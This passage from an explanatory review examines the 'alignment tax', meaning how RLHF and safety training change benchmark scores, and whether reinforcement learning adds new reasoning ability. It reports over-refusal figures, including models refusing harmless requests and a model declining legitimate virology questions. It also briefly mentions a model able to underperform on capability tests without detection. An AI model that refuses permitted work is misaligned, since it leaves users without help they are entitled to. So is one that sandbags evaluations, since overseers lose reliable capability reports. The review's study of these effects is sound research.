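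There is stronger evidence that the amount of RLHF affects the tax, because Lin and colleagues saw the tax grow within a single model. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they doubled the length of training for their smallest model. Its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed in. RLHF can also fail outright. When Lin and colleagues set the penalty for drift too low in one type of RLHF, their models collapsed. Typical signs were sudden refusals and unfinished sentences.

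The evidence that training data affects the tax is even stronger. Adding pretraining text to InstructGPT's RLHF changed an average loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 1.6. This fits OpenAI's remark that, "without active effort", RLHF lowers exam scores. But Bai's large models kept their scores without added pretraining text, so adding it is one of several ways to avoid a tax.

The choice of tests may matter as much as any of these. On three of the eight InstructGPT tests (HellaSwag, RTE and SST), the model chooses among given options, and the average score rose by 2.2 points after ordinary RLHF. On the other five, the model has to write its answer, and the average fell by 12.5 points. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the only test on which the large RLHF models failed to beat the plain ones was TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer.

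If Ouyang and colleagues had used only the three multiple-choice tests, they would have reported an alignment bonus for a model that had become much worse at reading comprehension and translation. This strengthens the earlier concern about OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4, which left out free-response questions. The parallel is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option, while the GPT-3 tests compared the probabilities of the options.

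## Experiments that vary safety training alone

Post-training taught GPT-4 both to follow instructions and to refuse or redirect harmful requests. OpenAI's exam comparison measures the combined effect of both, so a gain from one can hide a loss from the other.

Suppose that learning to follow instructions raised GPT-4's exam average by three points, and that safety training then lowered it by three. Only the first score in this table is real:

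| Stage | Exam average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.7 | |
| After training to follow instructions | 76.7 | +3.0 |
| After safety training as well | 73.7 | −3.0 |

Safety training lowered the score by three points in this example, but anyone who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that there was no alignment tax. OpenAI's actual averages show a total change of +0.3 points but don't separate the effect of safety training from other effects. That total could reflect a gain of 0.3 points with no safety tax or a gain of 3.3 points with a safety tax of 3.

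A gain from instruction training could hide a loss from safety training, but probably only a small one, because the worked examples in the exam prompt left less for instruction training to add. Hiding a ten-point loss would take a gain of about ten points, so a hidden loss of two or three points is much more plausible.

Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing a helpful-only model with the same model after safety training. OpenAI had a pair of models close to this: GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the released version. It published no exam scores for the pair. Those scores wouldn't have fully isolated the effect of safety training anyway, since an early GPT-4 already refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. And if the scores varied as much as in the published comparison, a test using the 28 exams would fail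 to detect a true three-point loss about 40% of the time.

### A direct comparison at OpenAI

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of a model that differ in their safety training. The model was about the size of GPT-4 but trained on much less data. The helpful-only version went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on data that contained no unsafe requests. The second version also learned from safety examples that people had written and rated, which made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the reward model's data. The third learned safety mainly from a set of written rules.

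The rules work by changing the reward. A separate language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that certain statements are true of it, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". The total reward is

r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where r is the ordinary helpfulness reward, φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is the weight of that statement.

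Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse. The helpfulness reward might be 1.5 for complying, 1.2 for a refusal with a lecture and 1.0 for a short, polite refusal, so RLHF would favour complying. Now add weights of −3 for complying, +1 for refusing and −1.5 for criticising the user. If the grading model classifies each answer with full certainty, the totals become −1.5 for complying, 0.7 for the lecture and 2.0 for the polite refusal, so RLHF would favour the polite refusal. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least one point higher than each worse one. For harmless requests, they used rules that rewarded helping and penalised refusing.

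The table gives the results as percentages. For the first two rows, researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without disallowed content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
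| MMLU | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| GPQA | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| Lambada | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Safety training had little effect on scores on the four capability tests. The average was 74.8 for the helpful-only model, 75.4 for the model trained with human safety data and 74.3 for the one trained with rule-based rewards. Judging by the paper's error bars, the standard error of each difference is about one point, so neither safety-trained model differs significantly from the helpful-only one. An average loss of one or two points is still possible, but a loss of five is very unlikely.

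*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. These results are evidence that the loss is not inevitable, at least on tests of this kind.

The safety training made the models more likely to avoid disallowed content. On a sample of unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the helpful-only model avoided it 69% of the time. The figure rose to almost 100% with human safety data and to 96% with rule-based rewards.

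The human safety data also caused over-refusal. The helpful-only model refused about 2% of harmless requests, while the model trained with human safety data refused 15%. A user would notice that difference, but MMLU fell by only 0.3 points. The model trained with rule-based rewards refused 3%, so most of the over-refusal came from the particular training data, not from safety training in general.

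In an earlier attempt with the human data, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and got a perfect score for safety. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the reward model's training data, which contained too few examples of people giving needless refusals a low rating. They had to correct the data before they could make the comparison.

The experiment covered only erotic material, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. OpenAI's commercial models have to handle many more subjects, including biology and computer security, where harmful and legitimate requests can look much more alike.

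### When MMLU barely moves

A stable MMLU score is only somewhat reassuring, since other scores fell much further in the gradient-projection experiments described earlier. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides another example, using a model with a control that adjusts the strength of its preference training after that training has finished.

The control mixes the outputs of the model with and without preference training. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, or *logit*, which it then converts to a probability. Zhu and colleagues combine the two sets of logits:

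combined = λ · (logits after preference training) + (1 − λ) · (logits before it)

The model behaves as it did after supervised fine-tuning when the strength λ is 0, and as trained when λ is 1. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever the training changed. If training moved the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 60% and 40%, setting λ to 2 moves them to 69% and 31%. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, doubling λ from 1 to 2 has roughly the same effect as halving the drift penalty β.

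The preference data rewarded helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so this isn't a test of safety training alone. But it compares an instruction-following model with a more strongly aligned version of itself, without the earlier step from base model to assistant. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| Strength (λ) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
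|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

MMLU scores fell by 2 points between the lowest and highest settings, and scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell by almost 17. At the strength the model was trained to, the losses were 1 point on MMLU and 9.5 on GSM8K.

One reason for the difference may be that GSM8K problems take several steps, and a single mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each of five steps right 96% of the time solves 82% of the problems, but at 92% per step it solves only 66%. A small decline in reliability can cause a large fall on a multi-step test, but might hardly affect results on questions that mainly require recognising the right option. Some of the fall could also come from a change in how the model lays out its answers, because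 the researchers gave it no worked examples and a scoring program had to find the final number.

The pattern didn't hold for every model. Llama 3.1-8B's MMLU score stayed at about 60 throughout. Its GSM8K score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at normal strength but dropped to 54.7 at the highest setting.

Qwen also got worse at following a conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies out of ten, preference training improved its first replies, but the score for its second replies fell from 7.0 before training to 5.6 at the highest training strength. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about five executives' parking spaces. When then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it listed popular car colours in general. It gave the right order when the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request, so it could still do the task but no longer used the earlier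 conversation by default. The preference data contained only single exchanges, which probably explains the loss.

None of the 28 GPT-4 exam sections tested a second reply. But both GPT-4 models wrote out their reasoning, so a decline in multi-step reasoning as steep as Qwen's would probably have lowered their mathematics and physics scores.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives safety training more to disrupt. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from an ordinary Qwen assistant. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the set five times.

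The experiment compared two kinds of training response. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every response began with the same short thought and then refused. The other dataset was a sample from SafeChain, in which another reasoning model thinks at length about the request before responding. The table includes two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and its last column shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

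| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points. This more than erased the gains from reasoning training, leaving the model worse at mathematics and science than the assistant it started from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful requests.

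The smaller loss is less certain, because on GPQA it amounts to 14 of 198 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' answers are independent. But the model's scores fell on all three tests, and the drop on MATH-500 is statistically significant by the same calculation. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues didn't find this.

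DirectRefusal may have changed the model's habits more than its abilities. After 5,000 training examples that all contained the same brief thought, a model could easily learn to think briefly about everything, including competition mathematics. Making it reason at length again would help test this explanation, but the paper includes no such experiment.

Scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, fell by 23 points after safety training with DirectRefusal. Multiple-choice questions can therefore reveal a large safety tax when they are hard enough to need extended reasoning. A loss is easier to miss on questions that a model can answer from memory.

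These losses are much larger than those in Mu and colleagues' experiment, and the training method is the most likely reason. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, made safety examples a small part of a training run that also rewarded helpful answers. Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone, after reasoning training had finished, so nothing rewarded the model for keeping its skills. They describe their method as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models, but DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which they quote, describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

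### Attempts to reduce the tax

In the *Safety Tax* experiments, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from the same Qwen assistant lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, while s1.1-32B lost 7. SafeChain's responses came from another DeepSeek model, so they probably resembled what this model would have written. Huang and colleagues conjectured that familiar text does less damage. Training on such text might therefore reduce the loss, but it also made this model only slightly safer.

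Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea directly. Before safety training, they had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words. They threw out rewrites that ran on too long or commented on the task, and kept the original in those cases. Here are the results for s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, as averages over four reasoning tests and three safety tests:

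| Training data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |

Rewriting the safety examples in DirectRefusal reduced the alignment tax from 39 points to 9. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, another set of safety examples, where the tax was still almost 14 points. The method probably changes more than the wording, since it also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with many different ones. Either change could explain the improvement.

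The scores may not reflect knowledge alone. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while an ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size scored 57.4%. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed half of that knowledge. The researchers limited each response to 5,000 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may have reached the limit before finishing its answer. Part of the measured tax could therefore reflect changes in the length or layout of answers.

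Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten safety examples produced effective refusals. They suggest that the model could already distinguish harmful requests and that the training mainly led it to refuse them. If so, much of the damage from 1,000 examples may be avoidable.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to removing the measured tax. Its method uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for assessing a request's safety in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, acting consistently with its own assessment and offering useful alternatives. The model trains on mathematics, code and general questions at the same time, with gradient projection similar to the one described earlier to keep safety updates from harming reasoning. The average score on five general tests changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters,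 respectively.

Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while its MMLU score rose by almost 2. As in the GPT-4 comparison, other training could mask losses caused by the safety training, in this case practice in mathematics and code. When the researchers left out the general training data, the model's score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500 and from 33.7 to 30.1 on LiveCodeBench. The stable average is good news for a developer who wants a safe and capable model, but it doesn't measure the effect of safety training alone.

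The method's remaining cost is over-refusal:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7 | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 99.0 | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.1 | 22.3% |

The harmless requests in these tests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so refusal rates would be much lower in everyday use. Even so, the best version refused almost five times as many of them as the original model did. The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so the general test scores probably come from that version too. If so, its general average fell by less than a point, even though it refused nearly half of these harmless requests.

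OpenAI has tried to reduce over-refusal by rewarding safe and useful answers instead of simple refusals, an approach it introduced with GPT-5. Among its earlier reasoning models, o3 complied with 84% of the harmless requests in a standard test, o4-mini with 81% and their predecessor o1 with 86%, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. One of these requests was to translate the question "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

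OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. This is encouraging, but successive models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

### Abilities that developers mean to withhold

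Safety training is meant to cause some losses, such as when a model refuses to help someone plan a biological attack. Companies also test versions without refusal training to find out how dangerous a model could be if its refusals failed. These tests provide the comparison with a helpful-only model that the GPT-4 exam results lacked, but only for a narrow set of subjects.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) compares o1 before and after safety measures, calling the two versions "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Biology experts compared the model's answers to long questions about creating biological threats with answers by other experts, and judged the pre-mitigation model's answer more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI gives no overall figure for the post-mitigation model because that model consistently refused questions about some stages of the process.

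The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of o1 performed almost equally on tests of ordinary laboratory work. In one test, the models had to fix an experiment that had failed because of an error in a published procedure. The pre-mitigation version beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 6 points, and the post-mitigation version beat it by 8. On BioLP-Bench, a similar test, both versions scored 33–34%. Safety training had made o1 refuse certain dangerous requests without any visible loss in its performance on related laboratory work.

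The results for o3 and o4-mini were similar. On the long biology questions, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% at each of the five stages, while the versions intended for release refused every step that involved operational planning. OpenAI also tested the models in a simulated computer network, with and without refusals. No version could complete the main attack scenario, alone or with hints, so the models lacked the skill for it even when they didn't refuse.

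By the time of GPT-6 Astra, refusals had spread further into laboratory questions. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for each of its four tests of practical biology. One counts refusals and incomplete "safe completions" as errors, and the other counts them all as successes. The gap between the scores is the share of questions on which the model withheld an answer. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is then

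score with refusals as errors / (1 − share withheld)

On the test of tacit knowledge, meaning what scientists usually learn from experience, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly. It withheld an answer to 16 and got only 6 wrong, so its accuracy on the 44 questions it did answer was 86%. The same calculation for all four tests gives:

| Test | Refusals as errors | Refusals as successes | Withheld | Accuracy on the rest | Expert threshold |
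|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.4 | 80 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 48.4 | 63.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 | 36.4 |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8 | 63.1 | 7.3 | 60.2 | 31 |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 41.4 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 43.1 | 54 |

Whether Astra reaches the expert threshold on tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are scored. It falls well short if they count as errors, but passes if they count as successes (90%) or are excluded (86%). Its true ability is probably below 90%, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The 86% figure is also only an estimate, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI uses the higher score because overlooking a dangerous ability would be worse than overestimating one.

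A model can withhold an answer without refusing. A safe completion may leave out details and look like an incomplete attempt, much as GPT-4's noncommittal answers in the faux pas study looked like a failure to understand people. A model might also give wrong answers on purpose. Anthropic's description of its tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says it took 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some from a helpful-only version, and had another model check each for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. Such checks have limits, as OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers set out to make it do so.

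A helpful-only model avoids the problem of refusals but doesn't always score higher. OpenAI gave Astra and a new helpful-only model several prediction tasks based on unpublished laboratory data:

| Task | Astra | Helpful-only model | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
| How well coronaviruses enter different animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
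| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. These results show no sign of a large loss of underlying ability. However, the system card gives no error bars, and the two models may differ in more than their refusals.

Safeguards can also be outside the model. Anthropic offers one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use. Fable has additional classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, its scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger. Where they do, Fable scores about as well as Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This safeguard therefore lowers scores mainly in particular subjects, and it involves no forgetting.

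### Why a general exam misses these losses

School and professional exams contain few questions that would trigger a refusal. AP Biology, for example, covers cells, genetics and ecosystems. Its examiners have no reason to ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure, so a model could refuse all such requests and still get full marks.

Averaging would hide the effect of safety training even if an exam included one or two borderline questions. If safety training led GPT-4 to refuse one question on the 60-question AP Biology paper that it would otherwise have answered correctly, its score on that section would fall by 1.7 points and the average over 28 sections would fall by 0.06 points. The estimated standard error of that average is about twenty times as large as the 0.06-point drop.

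The same applies when a model refuses legitimate requests. Astra refused to answer 15% of the questions about unpublished laboratory procedures. Scientists had written these questions from procedures they used in their own laboratories, adding realistic mistakes for the model to find. A virologist with a failed experiment might ask much the same thing. In a risk assessment, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer such a question as a success because the model may be able to answer it. But the virologist gets no answer, so the alignment tax on that user's work should be measured with the lower score, which counts refusals as failures.

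How much of this caution is worthwhile depends on who is asking, and a test question doesn't include that information. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The safety tax can therefore differ between two people who ask the same model the same question, and an exam score measures the model under only one of those settings.

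## Whether exam ability comes from pretraining

OpenAI inferred that GPT-4's exam ability stems "primarily" from pretraining. At least for GPT-4, this follows almost directly from the scores, because the base model's average before any post-training was within 0.3 points of the RLHF model's.

Equal scores before and after RLHF show that one RLHF run added little on these questions, but not that post-training can't add exam ability. OpenAI's comparison would have looked the same even if some other kind of post-training could have raised the average to 90%.

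OpenAI also mixed parts of the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, into GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on GSM8K's separate test problems, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. If OpenAI had used the training problems in fine-tuning instead, any skill GPT-4 gained from them would count as a product of post-training.

Ordinary web text makes it even harder to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data for DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model can therefore pick up skills that another company's assistant gained in post-training.

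### Small training sets and prompted base models

If post-training mainly teaches a format, a small amount of it should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they call the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style of answer to give users.

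LIMA is a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. People compared its answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most informative, because the two models differ only in their fine-tuning.

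However, the raters were judging answers to everyday requests, such as planning a trip, and a well-written answer can please a rater without being correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tests with objective scores instead. In mathematics, coding and questions that require several pieces of information, performance rose as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, so more data kept helping, but each extra example helped less. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

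Extra examples could make an existing skill more reliable, so steady improvement doesn't prove that the model learned something new. The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the program needed to get good performance out of a model. By that measure, pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

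Another approach changes only the prompt, not the base model's parameters. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt with a few example exchanges placed before every request. URIAL greatly narrowed the gap between base models and their tuned versions. The paper also compared the two kinds of model token by token, and at most positions both ranked the same next token as most likely.

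Two models that agree on 95% of the tokens in a 400-token solution still disagree on 20 of them, and any one of those disagreements could make the solution wrong.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) applied URIAL to more models, including GPT-4's base model. On MT-Bench, the prompted base models' first replies were competitive with those of the tuned versions, although most of the base models, including GPT-4's, still scored lower. Their second replies were much worse. The researchers suspect this was because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. If so, a better prompt might recover some of the loss.

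To test whether post-training lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't, researchers give the model many attempts at problems with checkable answers, both before and after post-training. They can't determine this from preferences or conversation scores.

### Measuring ability over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, which appeared earlier in the CodeLlama results. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

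Researchers usually estimate pass@k by sampling a larger number of answers, n, and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n samples are all wrong. With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 21 of these contain only wrong ones. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

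A simpler method would use the observed accuracy of 30% to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, explains that this method's scores are too low on average.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Take an invented test with 100 problems of four kinds:

| Number of problems | Chance of solving each in one attempt, before | After |
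|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 90% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1 for the whole test** | **21.8%** | **51.0%** |
| **Pass@100 for the whole test** | **89.3%** | **80.0%** |

Training more than doubles the score on a single attempt, because the model becomes much more reliable on problems it could already solve. But it no longer solves ten problems that it used to solve occasionally, so with 100 attempts it solves fewer problems than before.

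### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests. For mathematics, they compared four models before and after this training: Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images.

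The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up or overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

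The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress. The table gives scores as percentages:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
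| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly memorising the training set. The later decline in pass@256 may therefore have as much to do with the small training set as with reinforcement learning in general.

Shorter training runs left pass@256 almost unchanged. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms. On the new problems, three of these models scored slightly above the base model and three slightly below. On MATH-500, all six scored above it, by at most 1.2 points.

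Part of the gain in pass@1 probably came from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and noted that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to about 75% with training, but worked examples might have raised the base model's score too.

When k is large, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of the six it had solved. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guesswork is very unlikely to produce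 code that passes every test.

These results support OpenAI's inference for only one type of post-training. Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, a form of post-training that trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every number of attempts. Post-training can therefore add ability if it brings in material that the base model lacks.

### What a higher score consists of

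Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, makes a more detailed case that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability. Yang compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the limit on the length of the response.
- *Reliability* is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
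- *Reach* covers problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus problems that only the starting model could solve.

For example, a model that finishes half its solutions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%. If training teaches it to finish 90% of them, its score rises to 72% even though its finished solutions are no more accurate.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then looked at problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models reached 80% when they could write up to 64,000 tokens, so they had mostly needed more tokens.

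Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% still counted as such after more attempts or a reading of the solutions. In earlier experiments that Yang cites, even rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Such rewards can't teach a model mathematics, but they might make it apply its existing abilities more consistently.

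However, Yang's starting models had already been post-trained to reason at length, in many cases by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning added few new solutions to heavily post-trained models, but it doesn't measure how much of their ability came from pretraining.

### Evidence for new abilities

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training was too limited to show what reinforcement learning can do. The 2025 ProRL paper, which introduced a method for much longer training runs, reported that its model solved problems the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics problems with an 8,000-token limit and found that its whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. That gain is therefore poor evidence of new ability, but Yang's result doesn't settle what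 longer training did on other tasks.

Standard training also has a structural problem with very hard questions, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain. A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

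If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get a score of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training favours the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong 92% of the time.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to find problems near the limit of what a model can solve, fine-tune it on a few solutions from a stronger model, and then continue with reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method used only 20 selected problems in each of three rounds. Even so, some of the new ability may have come from the stronger model's solutions, as in distillation.

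In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid that ambiguity by controlling all of the model's training data. They pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" reduces to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter in at most 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final letter and on whether the steps were laid out correctly.

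The hardest problems took too many single steps to fit within the limit. On 32 of these, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning had taught it valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", that had never appeared as single steps in pretraining.

The researchers repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. The starting model, which had learned the individual steps through fine-tuning, rarely solved any of these even in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used one simplification that its training had never demonstrated or required.

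With a higher token limit, the starting models might have solved the same problems one step at a time, and Yang's method would then count the gain as finishing. But Abdulsalam and colleagues could inspect every step, and the shortcuts were new procedures even if a longer route could reach the same answers.

Results from other experiments differ on how much a model must already know before it can combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. On three-part problems, which were longer than any in training, a four-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning also helped a model combine skills in longer problems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model didn't improve, although it could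 do each part separately.

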